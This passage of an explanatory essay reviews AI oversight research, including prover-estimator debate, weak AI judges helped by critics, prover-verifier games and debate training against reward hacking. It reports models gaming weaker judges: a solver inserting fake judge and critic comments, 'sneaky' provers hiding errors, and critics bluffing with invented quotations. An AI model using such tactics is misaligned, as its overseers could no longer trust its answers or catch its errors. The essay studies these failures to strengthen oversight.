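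Suppose the ruler makes a false claim and splits it into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The advocate says that exactly one part is false and gives each part a 90% chance of being true, which fits its view that the whole claim is false. The ruler then picks a part and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the part is true and the advocate's figure was 10 points too low, but one time in ten the part is false and the figure was 90 points too high, so the ruler gains nothing on average. Under the older rules, the advocate would have had to name the false part and would have guessed wrong nine times out of ten.

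Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees, which use a measure of stability called ρ (rho) and the number of levels in the debate, d. Completeness means that an honest prover who can answer every smaller claim and has a stable enough argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however much computing power the estimator has. Soundness means that for every possible prover, some estimator with comparable computing power can keep the prover's average reward to about

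P(prover's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1)

plus a small error that the estimator can shrink with more computation. A prover that gives wrong answers more often therefore earns less. Soundness holds even if the prover's argument is unstable.

### When small doubts add up

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. Suppose a water plan depends on ten claims, such as that the reservoir refills each winter and that the pumps can lift enough water. In the table, each claim is true or false independently of the others.

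| Chance that each claim is true | Plan works only if all ten are true | Plan still works if one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.996 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

If a plan works only when ten claims all hold, a judge who is 99% sure of each claim can be about 90% sure of the plan. If the judge is only 90% sure of each, the plan probably fails. People can rarely tell 99% from 90% by intuition, so the judge can hardly tell which case applies.

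Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of changing, even if the errors are not independent. If ten claims must all hold, ρ is 10, because when each has a 10% chance of being wrong, it could be certain that one of them is wrong. If the town keeps its old wells as a backup, so that the plan still works when any one claim is wrong, ρ falls to 5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies found effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before they were no longer a majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

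The 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The error came from that version's definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities, the chance that a claim is true given the answers to other claims. The new definition uses the chance that each claim is true when considered alone. The two can differ widely. If exactly one of ten claims is false and nobody knows which, the tenth has a 90% chance of being true when considered alone, but no chance once the first nine are known to be true. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the paper after its first version, found and fixed the error.

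### Good plans that the ruler cannot defend

The stability condition protects judges from a dishonest advocate in the estimator's role, which could otherwise defeat a good plan by spreading its doubt across many claims. Suppose a sound plan has ten main parts, each with ten components, and each component rests on ten basic claims. All 1,000 basic claims must hold. The advocate says the plan has no chance, gives each main part a 90% chance of being true, and says that exactly one is false. When the ruler picks a part, the advocate divides the 10% doubt among its ten components, at 1% each, and then divides a component's 1% among its ten basic claims, at 0.1% each. These figures are consistent at every level, so the ruler gains nothing until a person confirms the final claim, and even then the advocate's estimate for that claim is off by only a tenth of a percentage point.

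Whether the advocate gains from this lie depends on the ρ that the designers used to set the stakes. If the last round has a stake of 1 and the designers chose ρ = 4, the advocate gains from lying, because it denies the ruler an opening reward of 1/256, or about 0.004, and loses only 0.001 at the end. If they chose ρ = 10, the opening reward is only 0.0001, so the advocate loses more than it gains. But the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d. With three levels, ρ = 4 requires 64 debates and ρ = 10 requires 1,000, as many as there are basic claims. For an argument in which every claim must hold, the procedure therefore saves little work compared with checking them all.

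Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose to reject a prover's arguments if all of them are less stable than the protocol allows, even when both debaters know that the answer is correct. In government, this would put a heavy burden of proof on the ruler. Suppose it proposes 100 plans with long, fragile arguments, of which 95 are sound and 5 contain a hidden error. If the judge refuses them all, the town avoids 5 bad plans and loses 95 good ones. Refusing them all is worthwhile only if the average bad plan does more than 19 times as much harm as the average good plan does good. That might be true of plans to replace every water source in a region at once, but probably not of plans to repair a bridge. Refusal can also be dangerous, because the existing bridge may collapse while the ruler looks for a better argument.

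The burden might still lead the ruler to make better plans. A plan that keeps the old wells in reserve costs more money, but it is easier to defend than one that needs ten things to go right, and less likely to leave people without water. Where everything must hold, as in a mathematical proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that later protocols could require a proof that a computer can check, and keep prover-estimator debate for less exact claims.

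Claims about evidence raise a different problem, because several pieces of evidence make an argument stable only if they don't all fail together. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the first version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) ask whether a human judge could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent. This could be difficult under an AI ruler. Twenty studies of a town's water use may look like strong support for a plan, but if they all use the ruler's meter records, they will all leave out the houses without meters.

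### Barnes's objection

Commenting on that summary, Barnes praised the technical work but said it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness, which requires accepting long honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones that look the same. Soundness alone is easy, because a judge can ignore every argument that might be obfuscated. She also said the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors can build up, including proofs that need every step to be correct. She thought the paper's title was somewhat misleading.

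Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, replied that most people who knew about the problem had probably not thought of it as one of completeness alone, so the result should change their minds. Irving agreed with Barnes's broader assessment, and the summary leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes's objection is right about the fragile arguments she and Christiano worried about, since the protocol rejects those whether or not they are true. But the protocol achieves more than a blanket refusal of long arguments, because a long argument can pass if it is stable. How much this helps a society under an AI ruler depends on how many of the ruler's important plans could have stable arguments.

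Barnes would prefer a procedure that determines whether the debaters could find an error if one existed. Such a procedure could accept a long and fragile proof from a mathematician who understands its structure, and reject a list of 1,000 blocks that nobody has inspected.

### How strong the estimator must be

The condition on computing power matters most for a weaker advocate. The soundness proof builds the estimator out of many calls to the prover's own strategy, so the advocate would in effect have to run the ruler many times. The upper limit on the estimator's size also includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each split. This factor is 128 when the prover splits a claim in two and about 11 billion when it splits a claim into ten. A real estimator might need much less computing power, but the theorem does not cover one that is much weaker than the prover.

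A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving answered that the theory assumes the two have similar abilities, and that a stronger prover could find arguments the estimator can't defend against. The estimator has to know what the prover knows, which he thinks is possible if the two are similar and the estimator can see the prover's thoughts or context. An advocate with a copy of the ruler and access to its reasoning would no longer be the less capable party.

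The soundness guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and only for an estimator that has adapted to a prover whose strategy is already fixed. A town facing one very large plan can't rely on an average, and a ruler might change its strategy after seeing how the advocate responds. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but constructs it from the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find. In practice, developers would have to hope that training produces one.

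Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with small language models. The prover and the estimator started from the same one-billion-parameter model and debated questions about long reading passages, with larger AI models in place of the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover barely changed, and the smaller claims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

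Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn, but say that their results do not refute the theory. They did not test obfuscated arguments. To save computing time, they kept the debates shallow, which ruled out many of the settings where such arguments arise, and they did not build a set of test cases with hidden flaws. They also trained the estimator to match the judges' answers instead of using the protocol's own rewards, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the protocol would work with capable models. It is even weaker evidence of how a weak estimator would fare against a strong prover, since both sides began as the same model.

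A much weaker advocate may do better as the prover, because the completeness guarantee holds however powerful the estimator is. Suppose the advocate claims that the ruler's demand figure leaves out 6,000 people, and supports this with address lists, electricity bills and visits to a sample of the houses. The ruler, as estimator, can assign whatever probabilities it likes, but if the advocate can answer every question about its own case and the case is stable, the advocate comes out ahead on average. However, the advocate can use this role only if it has already found the missing people.

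## Critics of code and logic puzzles before a weaker judge

To find the missing people, the advocate has to act as a critic, a system that identifies errors in another system's answers. Researchers at OpenAI built early AI critics, including those in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (William Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and CriticGPT, presented in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (Nat McAleese and colleagues, 2024). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the critiques in these studies helped people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code, but that the critics also invented problems. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics, but that their own answers were harder to criticise. A weaker advocate would therefore have a smaller model's skill at criticism and a larger model's answers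 to criticise.

### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weak AI judge tell right answers from wrong ones. One model, the proposer, answers a problem. A critic reads the answer and agrees or disagrees with it, both make speeches over two rounds, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. Because the critic can agree and shares in the win if the answer is right, its job is closer to checking than to advocacy. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argues for its answer unopposed.

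The team used 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+, in which a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. It also used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge always sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, whereas in many earlier debate experiments the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, so they could help the judge simply by quoting it.

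The main measure is macro-F1. For the wrong answers, the F1 score is

2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

where "caught" counts the wrong answers the judge rejects, "missed" counts the ones it accepts, and "false alarms" counts the correct answers it rejects. The correct answers get a score of the same kind, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and a lazy judge accepts all of them. It is right 70% of the time, but it scores 0.82 on the correct answers and 0 on the wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

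In each pair below, the first model was both proposer and critic, and the second was the judge. The last column gives wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers.

| Problems | Proposer and critic (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Change in macro-F1, in points | Wrongly accepted: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% |
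| Grids | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Grids | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two changes are not, although the study could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points. The gain for the larger Qwen pair depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and do its own tests, which led it to reject correct programs when no critic was present. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points.

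A judge can raise its macro-F1 simply by rejecting more answers, but the error rate also fell, from 19% to 8% for the Gemini pair, 30% to 19% for the Opus pair and 20% to 12% for the larger Qwen pair. Nearly all of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, and they did not reject noticeably more correct ones. Such a procedure would therefore block few additional good plans from a ruler, but it would still let many bad ones through. Of the 47 wrong answers Opus 4.6 gave, Opus 4.5 accepted about 33 after consultancy and about 22 after debate.

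### One objection does most of the work

The critic's first message accounted for nearly all the gain. When the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening stance, its verdicts for the three successful pairs matched those from the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For the Gemini pair, this shorter version cost about $0.13 a puzzle, compared with $0.49 for the full debate.

On the code problems, adding a second consultant that wrote and defended its own answer was no substitute for a critic. Compared with having one consultant, the larger Qwen judge did not measurably improve, and the smallest judge did 5.6 points worse.

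A society could therefore start with a simple procedure in which an advocate files one written objection to a decision and the judge checks it. But the models in this study were not trained to win such debates, and a ruler with that training might use its right to reply more effectively. A reply can also matter when the two sides know different things. The ruler in the water example might answer that it had counted the private wells under another heading, which the judge would need to know.

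### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions to explain why the pairs differed. The first is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Being better at checking answers than at solving problems was not enough, because every debater had that advantage. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems scored 76% to 91% when they checked answers.

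The team tested this condition by showing the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to a stronger judge, the same model that had written both the answers and the criticisms. Its macro-F1 was 0.84 after debate, almost the same as the weaker judge's 0.83, and 0.81 after consultancy, compared with the weaker judge's 0.69. The gain from debate over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could find most of the errors without help.

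Second, the judge must check what the critic says rather than trust it. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31% after a debate and 16% when it saw just the critic's opening. With a critic present, it tended to summarise what each side had said. The judges in the three successful pairs did their own checking in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts. Another AI model produced these rates by reading the transcripts, and the team had not yet compared its labels with a human reader's.

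The same two pairs failed both conditions, so the study can't show whether a careful judge would benefit from a critic no better than itself, or whether a careless judge would benefit from a much better critic. Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule, and the three successful pairs were the most capable overall.

The first condition compares the critic only with the judge, not with the proposer. If it holds more widely, an advocate before a town council needs to be better than the council at spotting bad plans, but it doesn't need to be better than the ruler. If the ruler judges its own case, the advocate would not meet the condition, because it is weaker than the ruler. It could then add little except facts the ruler lacked, such as facts about the pumps on the east side of town. The experiment did not test whether a critic could help by supplying missing facts, since the proposer,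 critic and judge all saw the same problem.

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring both conditions on a sample of cases with known answers before relying on a critic. A town could use old decisions whose outcomes are known. It would learn less about new kinds of decisions, where it may most need an advocate.

### Two numbers that break a program

One of the code problems shows how little an objection may need. Given n and a target s, the program must arrange n points in a tree, where every point except the first has a parent. A point's size is the number of points in the branch that starts there, including itself. The sizes must add up to s, and the largest number of children under any one parent must be as small as possible. If no tree has sizes that add up to s, the program must print "No".

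Three points can form only two shapes. In a chain, the sizes are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. If two points hang from the first, the sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. Totals of 3 and 4 are therefore impossible. In general, the smallest possible total for n points is 2n − 1.

The proposer's program rejected targets smaller than n, when it should have rejected all targets smaller than 2n − 1. With n = 3 and s = 3, it printed "Yes" and gave a tree whose sizes add up to 5.

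When the judge saw only the program, it traced the sample inputs from the problem and one easy case, and accepted the program. After the debate, it traced the program line by line with n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected it. The program passed only four of the ten hidden tests, so the rejection was correct. Anyone could repeat the check by typing in two numbers and adding up three sizes, without understanding the search method that makes up most of the program.

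The paper credits the critic with the decisive argument here, but its own transcript shows that the critic had endorsed the program. While preparing its speech, the critic worked out that n = 2 and s = 2 should produce "No" and that the program would probably print "Yes". It defended the program anyway, because its instructions forbade changing its position. In its next speech, the proposer dismissed that input as an extreme edge case, and the judge then built a similar one.

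Something similar happened in the paper's grid puzzle example. The critic noticed that the proposer had copied the original grid into a second corner of its answer, but dropped the objection because it couldn't say what belonged there. The judge pursued the objection, saw that in every example the original grid appeared only once, and rejected the answer. In both cases the judge seems to have benefited from a doubt the critic had raised and abandoned. An advocate should therefore be free to change its mind and to report a suspicion it can't yet prove, as long as the judge treats it as something to check.

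### When the critic is wrong

Across the five pairs, the critic endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of all cases. It invented an objection to a correct answer less often, in 1% to 2% of cases on the grids and 3% to 11% on code. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between grids and code to how easily others can check the objection. A made-up rule about a grid has to fit several examples, but a made-up account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge who isn't running the program.

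In one such case, the critic traced a correct program but skipped a line that lowers a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the skipped line, but the critic repeated the same trace. Running the program once would have shown that it prints 3.

Judges mostly made the same mistakes as their critics. On the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. For the larger Qwen pair, the team reported that the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labels correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop probably occurs because problems that mislead a critic are likely to be hard for the judge too. But a judge that did all its own checking should depend less on the critic, so even a judge that traces programs line by line may be deferring more than it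 appears to.

False objections would matter more under a competent ruler than they did in this study, where between 26% and 40% of the answers were wrong. The larger Qwen critic caught about 73% of the wrong programs and objected to about 5% of the correct ones. If an advocate had the same rates and the ruler made 20 wrong decisions out of 1,000, the advocate would object to about 15 of the wrong decisions and about 47 of the correct ones. A judge who always trusted the advocate would then overturn about three times as many correct decisions as wrong ones.

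The judge also needs a standard for deciding which objections are right. In earlier experiments on another set of programming tasks, BigCodeBench, judges wrongly accepted answers at a rate of 90% after a debate and 30% when they saw only the answer. The team blamed faulty tasks and tests rather than debate itself. Under one task's instructions, both the first and last day of a period count, so 1 to 10 January is ten days, but the test accepts only nine. The team's AI reviewers found at least one such problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Government decisions often have no answer key, and a judge may have to decide what a rule means before deciding whether the ruler broke it.

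### Critics weaker than the author

In all five of the study's pairs, the critic was the same model as the proposer, so only the judge was weaker. The results therefore don't show that a weaker advocate could criticise a ruler's plans. To test that, researchers could keep the proposer and judge fixed and use progressively weaker critics until the judge no longer benefited from their criticism.

A critic that uses the same model as the proposer has all the proposer's skill, but it also shares the proposer's knowledge and biases, as *RealCritic* (2025) points out in its comparison of models that criticise themselves with models that criticise others. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) builds this overlap into a mathematical model. A checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the errors that its own model tends to make.

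Suppose a fifth of the ruler's errors fall in a blind spot that the critic shares with it, and the critic catches 90% of the rest. One critic then catches 72% of all the errors. Two copies that check independently catch 79%, and no number of copies can catch more than 80%. A less skilled advocate built from a different model might catch some of the errors in the shared blind spot.

A critic's independence also depends on what it has already read. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI agent that works on unsolved mathematical problems and has critics review each draft. On one problem that the agent had only partly solved, a critic that had followed the earlier work accepted drafts at seven stages, while a critic that started afresh rejected all of them. Critics also accepted a wrong proof that relied on a technical claim its references did not support. They rejected every version of another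 proof that human referees found correct apart from minor revisions. When the developers gave the wrong proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, it partly identified the weak point but asked for only minor changes. An advocate could likewise find the flawed paragraph in a plan and fail to see that the flaw ruins the whole plan.

Stronger models also make errors that are harder for a weaker critic to see. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had a range of models check one another's answers, and found that stronger models' wrong answers more often passed as correct. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, while a strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake. The water plan has this kind of flaw. Its first figure is a count that leaves out 6,000 people, and every later figure follows correctly from it. An advocate would do better to question the plan's assumptions than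 to look for contradictions within it.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a critic weaker than the model it criticizes. A 1.7-billion-parameter model comments on answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, which then revises them. This resembles a ruler that wants correction, because the critic has no separate judge to convince and the larger model can work out what a vague comment means. The larger model may also follow bad advice, so the experiment compares criticisms that led it from a wrong answer to a right one with criticisms that did the reverse. The experiment's main purpose is to use such criticism in training.

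In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), eight AI models, some much weaker than the best, set one another mathematics questions and criticised the answers. The team used the results to rank the models, and the rankings stayed consistent when weaker models replaced people as the judges of disputed claims.

That is encouraging about weak judges, but a ranking doesn't show how often a weak critic found a real error in a strong model's answer. A direct test would have to count the errors found, because a critic can have a high share of correct verdicts without finding any. If a strong author is right 95% of the time, a critic that never objects will be too.

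Marro and colleagues' procedure may be more useful to an advocate than their rankings. A critic who claims an answer is wrong must support the claim with a "witness", such as a counterexample or a faulty line of algebra, that a judge can check by reading only a small part of the answer. A panel of other models rules on the claim, and if the panel is not unanimous, people decide. If the judges uphold a witness, the answer is wrong. An answer survives scrutiny when no critic produces a witness, though it may still be wrong.

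The critic can also win without finding an error, by showing that the answer omits a step the judge needs to check it. This effectively puts the burden of proof on the ruler, which would help an advocate that suspects a flaw but can't identify it. For example, if the advocate pointed out that the ruler never says which users are included in its demand figure, the ruler would have to list them or lose, as long as the judge agreed that the list matters.

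## Training a strong model against a weaker checker

The proposers that Elasky and colleagues studied had learned nothing from earlier debates. A ruler might face the same advocates and judges for years, and if its training rewards winning, it can learn something from every verdict about what the judge accepts. After a thousand appeals, it may have become better at planning or only better at persuading the judge, and it would win more often in either case.

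### Provers that practise on a verifier

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets up a simple version of this contest. A weak verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while a stronger prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong. When the question was whether a picture contained a blue plus sign, the prover learned to send the sign's position and the verifier learned to look there. If there was no plus sign, the prover sent the position of whatever looked most like one, and the verifier looked there and answered "no".

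The result depends on which side commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can infer the truth from the prover's habits, so a prover that always wants a "yes" does best by sending messages that carry no information. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after a disinformation tactic. They prove that if the verifier commits first, before anyone has seen the question, the game reaches equilibrium only when the verifier can confirm every true "yes" and no prover can trick it into accepting a false one. For a ruler, this favours a judge who publishes a standard of proof before seeing the plan.

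Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried the idea at OpenAI with language models and school mathematics. Their prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Each round, the team trained the verifier on solutions marked right or wrong, including those from earlier rounds, and then trained the prover against it.

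The verifier became harder to fool in later rounds, when the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that scored as well as correct ones. Larger verifiers also took more training to fool. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, none of the three kinds of attack succeeded after the first round, even with 8,000 training steps. The wrong solutions also became subtler. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, while a later one might translate one phrase of the problem into the wrong equation and do the rest correctly.

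The team also gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, the contractors got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but if it holds, a ruler that learned to fool people's advocates might also learn to fool the people.

A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than the helpful prover, but its solutions grew longer and became largely unintelligible, while the helpful prover's stayed readable. The loss of accuracy that comes with readable solutions is known as the "legibility tax". Kirchner and colleagues think that having one model find the answer and another write the explanation might reduce this tax. An AI ruler could likewise plan in whatever way works best, provided it also had to produce a case that others could check.

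The verifier could be too small or too large. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When it was the same size as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust. Perhaps the prover could predict its mistakes, although the team could not rule out poorly chosen training settings. A copy of the ruler may therefore not be the best checker of its plans.

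This training needs a known correct answer to every problem. School mathematics problems have known answers, but a town might not know whether a water plan was sound until the first dry summer. These games also have nobody arguing against the prover, so the verifier has to find every error itself.

### A judge that learns nothing

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind added an opponent and withheld the correct answers in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model attempts many tasks, an AI judge scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Arnesen, Rein and Michael had earlier trained debaters with a model as judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), but they assigned the debaters answers to defend.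 The DeepMind model chose its own answers, so training could make those answers better or worse.

Reward hacking happens when a model learns to raise its score without getting better at the task. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts 65 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The model then learns to sound more certain, and the judge accepts 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones. The model's score rises from 75 to 96, but it still gets 30 questions wrong.

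Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. A judge that is always right scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. In the example, the judge's score falls from 0.63 to 0.20.

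The model in training was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The team compared three conditions. In the first, the model wrote a solution and the judge accepted or rejected it. In the second, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times, and the solver and critic split the reward according to the votes, so if six votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the third, there was no judge, and the solver was rewarded for matching the true answer.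 In the first two conditions, the team used true answers only for measurement.

| Condition | Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | Judge reads the solution | 72.63% |
| Critic | Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.74% |
| True answers | Solution matches the known answer | 77.30% |

The critic therefore recovered this share of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with true answers:

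(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

On 1,000 problems, that is about 21 more correct solutions, out of a possible 47. The team ran the first condition three times, the second four times and the third only once. It calculated a 99.87% chance that the critic is a real improvement, but concedes that this figure overstates the certainty because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

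The results after the peak matter more. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before. A developer who has the correct answers could stop training at the peak, but a council doesn't have them for most of a ruler's decisions. If the ruler starts to win more appeals, the council can't tell from that alone whether the ruler's plans have improved.

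### How the solver won without a critic

The solver learned to include fake comments from the judge or the critic in its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written opinions shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A council could notice that change in its own judges without knowing the right answers.

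In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile, in order, during the day, and a secretary always types the letter on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and counted the 2^7 sets of earlier letters that might remain, and the judge accepted its answer of 128. The solver also wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", using the critic's name although this condition had no critic.

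But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it partway through the afternoon. If k earlier letters remain after lunch, letter 9 can come in any of k + 1 places or not at all, which makes k + 2 orders. The total over all 128 possible sets of remaining letters is 704. A critic could have exposed the mistake by asking what happens if letter 9 arrives after some of the others have been typed that afternoon.

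When there was a critic, the solver stopped impersonating the judge, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one case it found a lower limit for a quantity and based its answer on that value. The critic explained in a few sentences that the quantity could not equal that limit, because an equation that needed three real solutions would then have only one. The judge confirmed this by working through the algebra and rejected the answer.

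Tricks that work on a judge in one subject may also carry over easily to others. Kenton and colleagues found that gains in the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than gains from training on true answers did. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, while each problem needs its own mathematics. A ruler that found a judge's weakness in a case about water could then exploit it in cases about schools and housing.

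### Giving the solver a reply

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written opinion to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply slowed it further. With both, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critic. In early tests with the normal judge, letting the solver reply had made no difference.

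The extra round did not make the arguments more honest. Before the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. The solver replied in bold type and capitals, accusing the critic of misrepresenting it. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it heard the reply, perhaps because each side had a reason to expose the other's bluffs. Elasky and colleagues found that a single objection gave almost all the benefit when no model had been trained to win. If the ruler learns to win, a judge who can't check an objection may also need to hear the reply.

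### Why critiques had to be short

In early tests without a word limit, the critic began writing much longer messages and won on almost every problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title as the paper, reports that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. A solver that loses no matter what it writes gets no useful signal about which solutions are right.

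The critic had three advantages. The judge tended to favour long messages. The critic also spoke second, so it could adapt its attack to the solution, while the solver had to write something that would withstand any attack. And the critic received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded. Critics prompted to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

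The team therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to how far it exceeded the limit. The solver's replies had the same limit, but its solutions and both sides' hidden reasoning did not. This kept the contest balanced, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

The critic still bluffed within these limits. One problem asked which values of x made three logarithms form a geometric sequence, where each term is the previous one times a fixed number. The solver correctly answered 64 and 1/4, but the critic alleged a contradiction in how the solution handled zero. The judge substituted x = 64 and found that the logarithms equaled 6, 4 and 8/3, each two-thirds of the one before. It checked 1/4 the same way and rejected the objection.

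The limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the judge could then miss flaws in the solver's work. The experiment did not measure this effect, and peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. But a few sentences are often enough to explain an error in competition mathematics. An advocate might need far more than 150 words to show that two clauses in distant parts of a law conflict, or that twenty studies all depend on the same faulty records.

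A separate test suggests that length was not the critic's only difficulty. The team trained critics using true answers while keeping the solver fixed. Critics that only had to label solutions right or wrong learned to do it reasonably well. Those that had to convince the judge of the right verdict improved slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were erratic or hard to change. An advocate that gets better at finding flaws may therefore not win many more appeals.

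### Spurious objections in a similar experiment

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind say that accuracy rose in that experiment but reward hacking worsened, because the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They attribute the difference from their own result mainly to the starting point. Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of its problems, and the judge was already accurate on them, so the critic had little to gain from finding real errors. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially held the model back by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). The DeepMind experiment used more capable models and harder problems, so the solver and the critic both still had something to learn.

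This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment isolates it. Without a word limit, the DeepMind critic also learned to exploit the judge, so the limit may account for much of the difference. Researchers could test this by running both sets of problems with and without the same limit.

The two teams also judge success in a way that suits developers better than a town. After training, the DeepMind team would keep only the solver's first answer, so a dishonest critic does little harm if the solver learns more mathematics. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. But in a town, each verdict takes effect. If an advocate blocks a sound pipeline with a spurious objection, the town goes without water, even if the ruler draws up a better plan next time.

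### Rules for hearings

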